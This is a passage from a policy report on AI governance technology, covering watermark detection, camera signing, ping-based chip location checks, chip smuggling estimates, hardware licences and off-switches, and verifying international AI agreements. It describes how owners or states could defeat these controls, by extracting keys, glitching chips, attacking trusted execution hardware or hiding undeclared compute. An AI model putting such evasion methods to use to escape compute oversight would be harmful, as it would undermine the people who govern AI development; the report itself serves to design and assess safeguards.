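*Forensic detection* looks for traces that AI leaves by accident, such as unusual patterns of noise in an image or phrases that a chatbot overuses. It needs no cooperation from the generator's developer, so in principle it could detect the output of open-weight models too. But the Code's drafters judged it not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements. Detectors are also trained on the output of existing generators, so they may fail on new ones.

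Marks will still catch careless deceivers and may help investigators trace a scam that used a commercial AI product. But an election authority can't rely on them to find fakes that someone has worked hard to disguise.

### Proving that real footage is real

A camera can sign each genuine picture as it takes it, as an alternative to finding every fake. Truepic, a company that authenticates images, has worked with the chipmaker Qualcomm to do this on smartphones, recording the time, place and device. California will require manufacturers to offer users a similar option on camera models first produced in 2028 or later.

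Signing authentic photos in the camera gives people a reason to preserve the mark. A journalist wants to keep the signature and will choose software that preserves it, whereas a deceiver wants to remove an AI label. Forging a signature is also harder than removing a label, because it requires a valid key or a flaw in the camera. Nikon suspended its signing service in September 2025 after a photographer used such a flaw to get one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera hadn't taken.

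A signature also can't show that the scene in front of the lens was real, since someone can photograph a screen. It may endanger a photographer by revealing where they were. Until most cameras sign their pictures, people won't be able to tell from a missing signature whether a picture is genuine. Fritz reports that the C2PA specification accepts expired and revoked certificates, a flaw that standards bodies can correct without new research.

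Text has no equivalent of a camera that signs photos as it takes them. An author can sign an article to take responsibility for it, but the signature doesn't prove that they wrote it without AI.

### Detectors the public can't use

A mark is useful only to people who can check it. The Code requires companies to offer free detectors, though small companies may charge heavy users. It also lets companies restrict plain-text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, because the results are less reliable and could mislead people. Companies must lift the restriction once better detectors exist. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview for such organisations and some businesses, while its file checker is open to everyone.

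Limiting access to a detector and its secret key also helps protect the watermark. An attacker who can query the detector freely can learn which changes evade detection, and one who obtains the key can forge the watermark. But restricting access also prevents ordinary readers from checking an article they doubt for a watermark.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, wrote in June 2026 that fact-checkers had to upload an image by hand to each AI company's detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a shared service, a common way for software to query every detector, or a public signal in the content that points to the right detector. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), an earlier draft made a publicly readable watermark mandatory for images, audio and video, but the final text makes it optional.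 Building a shared service mostly requires engineering and agreement among competitors.

### Verdicts by aim and medium

On Ansari's maturity scale, the answer differs more between the three aims than between the media:

| Medium | Labelling honest users' content (ordinary editing, no attacker) | Catching deceivers (a skilled user who removes the mark) | Proving that a recording is real (a forger without the signing key) |
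|---|---|---|---|
| Images and video | Deployable | Needs research | Near-term |
| Audio | Near-term | Needs research | Near-term |
| Text in files such as PDFs | Deployable | Needs research | No known method |
| Plain text over 200 tokens | Near-term | Needs research | No known method |
| Plain text under 200 tokens | Needs research | Speculative | No known method |

Watermarking is speculative in every medium against a deceiver who runs an unmarked open-weight model, or against a state with its own generator, because their output contains no mark to detect. A state might also obtain a manufacturer's signing keys, so methods for proving that a recording is real still need research to work against states.

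## Can a chip prove where it is?

Watermarks, misuse filters and off-switches fail against a state that runs its own models on its own computers. Export controls act earlier, by limiting the chips the state can buy. Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. But officials decide on a sale before the chip ships, and the chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone switches it on.

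The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, looks for diverted chips using trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers. These methods catch smugglers, but the system is struggling, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). If chips could prove where they are, BIS would know which ones to investigate.

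### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The shipments contained about 466,000 chips, many newer and faster than the H100. At 40% of peak speed, 660,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under five days, although the smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers.

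The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing, and about 90% of these come from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

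Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If all 300,000 chips did reach China, the true total would be 375,000 at 80% detection and 3 million at 10%. After discounting doubtful cases, Epoch AI gets a median of 530,000 by this method. A second method, which multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells, gives 700,000.

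Two earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent estimates.

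Large-scale chip smuggling is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence" of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged to a Senate committee that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms all qualify, as do periodic on-site audits.

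The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. Companies could therefore comply even if those techniques were weak, as with the EU's rule on marking content.

The department would also have a year to write a rule under which BIS receives a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or shows signs of tampering. It would have two years from the bill becoming law to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more after finishing that assessment to require them. Rehman objects to these deadlines, since the 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because owners who know when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand.

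On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Negotiators were expected to release the final text within days. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that one advocate of the measures had put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%.

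### How a ping limits the distance

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip that someone wants to hide, because the signals are weak indoors and easy to fake. *Ping-based location verification* instead measures how quickly the chip can answer a message:

1. During production, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
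3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
4. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to check that the right chip replied.
5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

If t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, the chip can be no further away than

d = v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, so if a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km from the server. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and the equipment at both ends adds delay. A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in air, about 300,000 km a second, in case the owner has built a radio link. That would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

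Even with this looser limit, a server in Singapore can rule out China, since the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. Ruling out China is harder for a data centre in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server in the city would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to do so, or 0.9 using the speed of light in air. A location check therefore needs trusted servers close to the approved data centres, especially near borders.

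The check can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. An owner can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light. If the reply takes 60 milliseconds, the chip could be 6,000 km away, or it could be nearby on a congested network. The check still works well for export controls, because an honest owner in Singapore only has to show that the chip is near Singapore. A slow reply is only a reason for BIS to ask more questions.

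### A stolen key, or no answer at all

Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that owners could easily route location pings through proxy networks. A proxy can hide an internet address, but the detour slows the reply, so it can't make a distant chip look nearby to a server that measures delay.

A stolen key defeats the check. Suppose a smuggler extracts the key from a chip, sends the chip to China and puts the key in an ordinary computer in Malaysia. The computer will answer correctly and on time, so the server won't detect that the chip has moved. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat the theft for each one. How hard that is depends on how well the chip protects its key.

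Switching the chip off is easier, as is disconnecting it from the server and continuing to use it. A ping can't disable a chip, so the owner loses nothing by ignoring it. BIS would know that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was. Honest owners' chips also stop responding when they break, go into storage or move to a network without internet access. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 chips go silent in a month, and that smugglers have taken 50 of those 1,000. BIS would have to ask owners to account for an average of 20 silent chips to find each smuggled one. These checks are manageable if owners have to produce the chip or explain its absence, but they require staff, and the smuggled chips may be in China before anyone visits.

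A reply also shows only where a chip was at that moment. With weekly checks, a smuggled chip could go undetected for up to a week, and a single check after installation would miss any later move.

The new rule also would not help with most of the chips already in China. Manufacturers could add a software check to existing chips through an update, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

### CSET's comparison of five methods

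Feldgoise and two colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared ways of locating chips in CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*. They grouped the methods into five categories:

- Physical inspections, in which someone visits the site.
- Mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends in hardware for checking.
- Video inspections.
- Inventory management tools, which are software that keeps track of a company's equipment.
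- Geolocation, by satellite, by analysing the networks a chip connects to, or by ping.

Of the methods assessed for verifying a chip's location, only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. With video, for example, an owner could film somebody else's chips.

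The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would probably detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is strong evidence of how the two methods compare, but weak evidence of how much smuggling either would prevent. According to Tavenner's interview, location checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know exactly how much the extra cost would deter. Feldgoise also says that pings have "serious limitations".

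CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors can find out whether a chip that doesn't respond to pings is broken or missing, and they don't need to check every chip in a building. If 5% of a data centre's listed chips are missing, a random sample of 60 serial numbers has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

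### What Nvidia says it can do

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, former physicist and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

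The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", and adds that prototypes already run on H100 chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

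Nvidia has since introduced a similar requirement. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, it announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and uses communication delays and other server data.

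It is therefore hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. Critics can more fairly call them untested, because none of this evidence comes from a trial against people trying to cheat. The trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Action Fund replies that this is a Catch-22, since nobody can validate it at that scale without deploying it. Companies could start with chips that smugglers are especially likely to want, as IAPS suggests, and pay outside experts to try to fool the system.

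### Security and sovereignty

Hoefer warns that location features would give hackers something new to attack and could expose sensitive sites. Nvidia argued more broadly in August 2025 that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). China's internet regulator had summoned the company shortly before over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

This is a stronger argument against remote shutdown than against location checks. A chip that signs a random number doesn't have to accept commands or reveal what it is computing, and the bill does not require a kill switch. A central list of chip locations would still be worth stealing, so BIS should store no more detail than it needs. Some critics also fear, with some reason, that location checks will lead to more intrusive controls. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence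 to operate an advanced chip, and the licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

Foreign customers may also dislike the US government monitoring equipment they own. Export Compliance Daily reported that some technology policy experts warned in 2025 that a tracking requirement would probably raise major privacy concerns among customers. Beijing has denounced the wider package of export measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

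Supporters answer that data centres without internet access could choose on-site audits instead. IAPS adds that reliable checks might let the US relax export bans and licence requirements that now cover whole countries, which would give honest buyers there something in return. Most buyers will probably accept a ping if it gets them chips they couldn't otherwise have, but fewer will as Chinese chips improve.

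### How ready location checks are

These ratings apply Ansari's maturity scale to the evidence above.

| Check | Cooperative owner | Owner that cheats | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ping shows that a chip is near an approved site | Deployable | Near-term, if keys are hard to extract | Needs research |
| Inspectors check a random sample of chips on site | Deployable | Deployable, if they arrive at short notice | Deployable only if the state lets them in |
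| Officials find a chip that has stopped answering | Deployable, because the owner can produce it | No known technical method | No known technical method |

Even a perfect location check would leave a large gap in export controls, because a Chinese company can rent chips in another country over the internet. Epoch AI left such arrangements out of its smuggling estimate, since US rules generally allowed them at the time. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to close this gap. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things that a regulator may need to verify: where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. A ping can verify only the location. To use Hoefer's example, the ping from a chip in Singapore would be the same whether the chip was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for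 an intermediary with ties to China.

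## Can a chip report or limit what it computes?

Several proposals go beyond location checks and would build hardware that can report a chip's work or limit it:

- *Verified compute reports*: the chip signs a statement of how much work it has done, so that regulators don't have to rely on a developer's own figures.
- *Expiring licences*: the chip runs at full speed only while it has a current licence from an authority.
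- *Caps on cluster size*: the chip can exchange data quickly with only a limited number of others, so that nobody can combine enough chips for a large training run.
- *Remote off-switches*: an authority can stop the chip even if its owner objects.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "pause button" for AI that combines several of these.

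### Keys, signed software and hidden data

All four proposals need a way to trust what a chip reports. The best AI chips already have the basic parts:

1. The chip holds a secret signing key, like the one used in location checks. The manufacturer burns it in so that software can't read it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its *firmware*, the basic software that controls the hardware. Firmware without a valid signature won't run. Engineers call this *secure boot*.
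3. The chip computes a hash of its firmware and settings and signs it with the secret key. This signed statement is an *attestation*. The computer's main processor produces a similar one for the rest of the software.
4. A remote service checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those of approved versions.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the company's version. Once the check succeeds, a customer can safely send the machine the key that decrypts its model.

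The model then runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the machine whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware encrypts data as it moves between chips and blocks other software from reading it. Companies sell this as *confidential computing*, for example to hospitals that want to use a cloud service without exposing patients' records. A regulator could also have a developer run an agreed program that tests a model or adds up its training compute, and the attestation would show which program ran without revealing the weights.

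However, an attestation covers only the software that a machine loaded. It doesn't count operations by itself, and a company could train a second model on machines with attestation turned off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that this kind of software can help verify what an owner did with a chip but can't stop the owner from doing something else.

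### What current chips can do

Nvidia has enlarged the protected area with each generation of chips:

| Generation | Chips protected together | Encrypted links between chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One, or eight in a special mode | Not in the eight-chip mode |
| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | Up to eight | Yes |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72, a full rack | Yes |

Nvidia says its Rubin system is in full production, and VentureBeat describes it as the first to extend confidential computing across a rack. Ansari's hardware study, from April 2026, still treated the technology as limited to single chips. But a training run on 10,000 chips would fill about 139 Rubin racks, and a regulator would want one trustworthy report covering all of them. In a June 2026 talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, Nvidia presented a way to link several machines but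 called it a challenge to attest even one rack as a single trusted system.

Confidential computing can run inference with little loss of speed. On eight-chip Blackwell systems, Nvidia measured losses of 1% to 7.5% in the number of tokens produced per second. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found losses of about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. Training on eight chips was 10% to 13% slower, because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data. If the same loss applied to a larger cluster, the 18-day training run in the earlier example would take two or three days longer. That is a small delay for a company that has to prove what it did, but Asad and Grunseid measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

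### Three ways to count operations

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small *security blocks* across a chip. Each block controls a simple but essential task, such as sending data left or right, and has an allowance of operations that starts at zero when the chip is switched on. To refill it, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs the number and sends it back, and the block checks the signature before increasing the allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and when none are left, the block stops working and the chip's calculations fail.

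Because the random number is new each time, an owner can't reuse an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or less than 0.5%. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. In the main design, the blocks store only a public key, so they contain no secret to steal.

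Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against *glitching*, in which an attacker briefly disturbs the voltage so that a security check passes when it should fail. Security blocks also measure only how much work one chip does, so they can't show whether 10,000 chips are training one model or doing 10,000 unrelated jobs.

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, are meant to answer that question. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This *guarantee processor* sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can inspect the data going in and out. Petrie and Aarne explain how a group of them could add up a model's training compute:

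1. Each guarantee processor gives its chip a new identifier and sets that chip's count to zero.
2. The count rises as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip that could have contributed to the data, with each one's count.
4. The receiving guarantee processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher count for each chip.

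The sum of the final log is the most compute that could have gone into the model. Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would reach 5,000, although the chips did only 3,000 operations. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, small compared with the data they already exchange.

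A developer could still try to train a model to just below a limit, save it, and reload it as outside data with a compute count of zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor check outside data, or delaying its use on the chips by about three months. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run, reaching 10^27 this way would require ten runs and nine delays, which would take more than two years.

The enclosure is the difficult part. It has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without giving an attacker a way in. It also makes repairs harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected interruptions. A sealed box that technicians can't open needs spare chips inside. Ansari adds that an attacker who defeats the guarantee processor defeats the whole system, whereas security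 blocks have no such single point of failure. According to Ansari, nobody had manufactured either design or tested it against physical attacks as of April 2026.

The cheapest option is to use the performance counters that the H100 already has. They record operations, memory use and traffic between chips, mainly to help programmers find out why a program is slow. A regulator could require companies to report these figures, and the manufacturer could add a maximum set by a licence. But owners can reach the counters through the firmware, and the counters' designers weren't trying to prevent fraud. Confidential computing is another obstacle. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiling tools turn off detailed tracing in this protected mode, because the measurements could leak the data that the mode is meant to hide. A manufacturer would probably have to add a separate signed report that gives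 only the total.

Ansari recommends existing counters for domestic rules that cover cooperative companies, and sealed guarantee processors for international agreements. This division seems sensible, but it means the countries that trust each other least need the design that is furthest from ready.

### Licences that run out

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of work. When the chip has done that work, it stops or slows down until the owner gets a new licence. In a version from RAND, the chip drops to 1% of its normal speed. Ansari notes that Intel already does something similar, charging customers to unlock features of processors they have bought.

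The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its licence can be delivered by any route, including on a memory stick. Licences also work better against smugglers than a "stop" signal, which a smuggler could block by shielding the chip. A smuggled chip stops by itself when nobody renews its licence.

Petrie argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) that new firmware could add such licences to existing chips within a year. The chips would need secure boot, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory, and the H100 appears to have all three. Firmware is easier to defeat than the thousands of blocks in his later design, because an attacker only has to glitch one check. Petrie expected the attack to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

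Licences limit how much computation chips can do, but not what it is used for. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so monthly licences for 10,000 chips would allow 10^25 FLOP, enough to reach the EU's threshold. The owner could use all of it to train one large model or to answer customers' questions. An authority that wants to prevent the training without disrupting the service to customers has to know how the chips are working together.

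### Slower links between chips

Limiting the speed of the links between chips is meant to solve this problem, because large training runs need much more communication between chips than most other work. In the *fixed set* proposal that Ansari describes, a chip could exchange data at full speed only with an approved group, or pod. One suggested limit for traffic outside the pod is 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 900 gigabytes a second for the H100's fastest links.

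Suppose the chips training a model with 70 billion weights have to share a two-byte update for each weight. Sharing these 140 gigabytes takes about 0.16 seconds at full speed and 140 seconds at the limit. Ordinary training does this every few seconds, so chips held to the limit would be idle nearly all the time.

But developers can train models with much less communication. The computers around the world that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that rate, a 140-second transfer would add 6% to the training time. Such methods have produced models with up to 10 billion weights, and it is unclear whether they can produce models that match the best ones. Even so, these methods make bandwidth limits a poor choice for hardware that would take years to design and stay in use for years afterwards. Ansari rates limits inside the chip as speculative and limits in a data centre's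 other network equipment as near-term.

FlexHEG could also cap the size of a cluster by encrypting everything a chip sends and giving the decryption keys only to approved chips. This wouldn't require guessing which speed is too slow for training, but a developer could still combine the results of several small clusters unless the guarantee processors checked data from outside the cluster as well.

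### An owner with a screwdriver

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the trusted execution environments in Intel and AMD processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they placed a small device between a processor and its memory chips. Some of the attacks recovered the keys that sign attestations, which let the researchers make an unprotected machine look protected. Nvidia's system was also affected because it relies partly on the main processor's attestation. Intel and AMD said their products were not designed to stop attacks of this kind.

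Most cloud customers can accept that limitation because they mainly worry about hackers and other customers, and the cloud company has its own reasons to keep strangers away from its machines. In AI governance, the company or state that owns the building may be the adversary. It can take a few machines apart in private, try again after each failure, and use a stolen key to sign false reports until someone notices and cancels the key.

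Better hardware would make tampering more expensive. IBM sells security processors in enclosures that detect drilling, unusual temperatures and other signs of an attack, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones. Petrie and Aarne still think that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they could not estimate how much this would cost per chip, which matters a great deal if the state has to attack its chips one at a time.

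### Evidence of tampering

*Tamper-evident* hardware must show traces of tampering but doesn't have to prevent it. Ansari proposes this standard for use against states. Petrie and Aarne also describe *tamper-responsive* hardware, which erases its keys or destroys the chip when its sensors detect an attack. One method is to blow thousands of microscopic fuses inside the chip.

The argument that treaties need only tamper-evident hardware is based on deterrence. The risk of discovery may be enough to deter a state that plans to stay in the treaty while secretly breaking the rules. A state that no longer minds being caught can expel the inspectors, and the other parties will then know that the agreement has ended. The hardware therefore only has to make secret cheating difficult, and inspectors can add cheap protection such as seals and cameras. Petrie and Aarne think that adapting existing seals,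 locks and cameras to AI data centres could produce a deployable system in one to three years. They also note that people have found ways to open some Cold War seals undetected, although doing this across much of a data centre would be harder.

This argument holds only if the other parties have time to respond. A state with 100,000 H100s that openly broke a treaty could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. If a month's warning is enough, tamper-evident hardware will do. If one more training run could give the state a decisive advantage, the treaty needs chips that stop working when someone attacks them, which is much harder to achieve. In a simple game-theory model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement without automatic enforcement could hold if early detection kept a cheater's chance of winning the race at or below 75%, the parties thought uncontrolled development carried at least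 a 10% risk of catastrophe, and they valued victory not much more than the existing balance of power.

Inspectors also need a way to find weaknesses that a state planted during design or manufacture. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved problem.

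### Eight years, and the chips already sold

Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would need about four more years to spread widely enough. If companies started at the beginning of 2027, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in hardware. They think add-on devices, such as a modified network card, could be ready in two to four years if they are easy to fit.

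The delay matters because governments can impose such rules only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this leverage could weaken sometime between 2032 and 2036, as China builds its own factories and training spreads across more locations.

Old chips quickly become a small share of the world's computing power. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, the world's installed Nvidia computing power was growing about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, chips sold before a changeover would make up less than 4% of the total four years later. But unless they broke down, they would still provide as much computing power as all the Nvidia chips installed on the day of the changeover, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them each year. A treaty that ignored old chips would therefore leave a large loophole, which grows with every year that manufacturers delay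 the changeover.

Some of these chips could receive new firmware, but only if the manufacturer signs it and the owners agree to install it. Baker and colleagues conclude that insecure chips may have to be replaced, or supplemented with monitoring devices outside the chip.

### A target for attackers

If chips need regular licences, anyone who steals the authority's signing keys can unlock every chip, and destroying all copies of the keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

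The rule for signing chip licences also determines who can switch off the chips. Suppose five governments each hold a key and any three can approve a licence. A thief would need three keys, and the system would still work if two were lost, but any three governments could switch off everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures would protect best against theft, but it would let any one government switch off the chips.

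A licence that lasts several days allows time to repair a broken connection before hospitals and banks lose their AI systems. But it also means the off-switch can take several days to work, which is too slow to stop an AI agent in the middle of a cyberattack. The cloud company's ordinary controls would be faster.

### A lever over other states

The more serious objection is political. The leading chip designers are American, so a country that buys chips with an off-switch may be giving the US government power over its economy. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, can inspect nuclear reactors but can't shut them down remotely. Petrie and colleagues admit that a global system for controlling chips would have "significant potential for abuse".

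Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to keep a state from using the system for its own purposes. Several rival states could have to approve every rule, or the hardware could only verify what chips do, with no power to stop them. They also consider a guaranteed minimum, a slower mode that nobody could take away. But if someone found a security flaw in that mode, the authority couldn't fix it without the owner's help.

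Verification-only hardware is the better choice for most agreements. It can't stop a state that openly breaks its promises, but governments are much more likely to accept it, and a thief who stole a key could forge reports but not shut down data centres. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Off-switches are easier to defend when the buyer has agreed to one in exchange for chips it couldn't otherwise import, and can still buy less advanced chips without one.

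### Maturity by function

These ratings apply Ansari's maturity scale to the evidence above.

| Function | Cooperative owner | Owner that cheats | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the chip and the software it loaded | Deployable for up to a rack; near-term for large clusters | Near-term, if the keys withstand cheap physical attacks | Needs research |
| Count operations | Near-term, with existing performance counters | Needs research | Needs research |
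| Limit the amount of work with expiring licences | Near-term, with new firmware | Needs research | Needs research |
| Limit cluster size with slower links | Near-term in network equipment; speculative in the chip | Speculative | Speculative |
| Disable the chip | Deployable, because the owner can switch it off | Needs research | Needs research, and few states would accept it |

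## Can outsiders verify that limits on AI development are being kept?

Chips that could report their own work even when a hostile state controls them are still years away, so for now outsiders need other evidence that a limit on AI development is being kept. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US would consider a pause if the risks of frontier AI became intolerable, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this an assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both want a deal but still refuse it because neither can tell whether the other would keep its word.

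Rival companies face the same problem under a domestic pacing rule. In both cases, an outsider has to verify that the computers it knows about do only permitted work, and that nobody has many computers it doesn't know about.

### Two halves and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into verifying *declared* computing, which the operator reports, and detecting *undeclared* computing. For declared computing, the verifier checks that models and outputs were produced as claimed and have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test. For undeclared computing, the verifier checks that known data centres have no unreported spare capacity and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

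Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that they need to look for undeclared activity as well as check what a country declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings it had not declared.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance on its own, so the system would still work if one failed.

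| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chip ran | A state may defeat them, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Nobody can yet prove from this data that a cluster did only the claimed work |
| Analogue sensors | Physical measurements such as power use | The verifier needs trusted computers to analyse them |
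| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

They assume the adversary is a state determined to hide its violations, and they limit the task to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Under these assumptions, they expect that a state could get around all the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but they are less independent of one another than the technical ones. A government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

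*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) makes explicitly pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification will be and still finds some workable approaches. The paper describes one that requires simple, single-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres, plus one data centre that both sides have checked and that can analyse secret data without revealing it.

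### Adding up the work

*Compute accounting* compares the work an operator declares with the work its chips could have done. If the declared jobs account for only 70% of a data centre's capacity, the operator has to show that the other 30% was idle.

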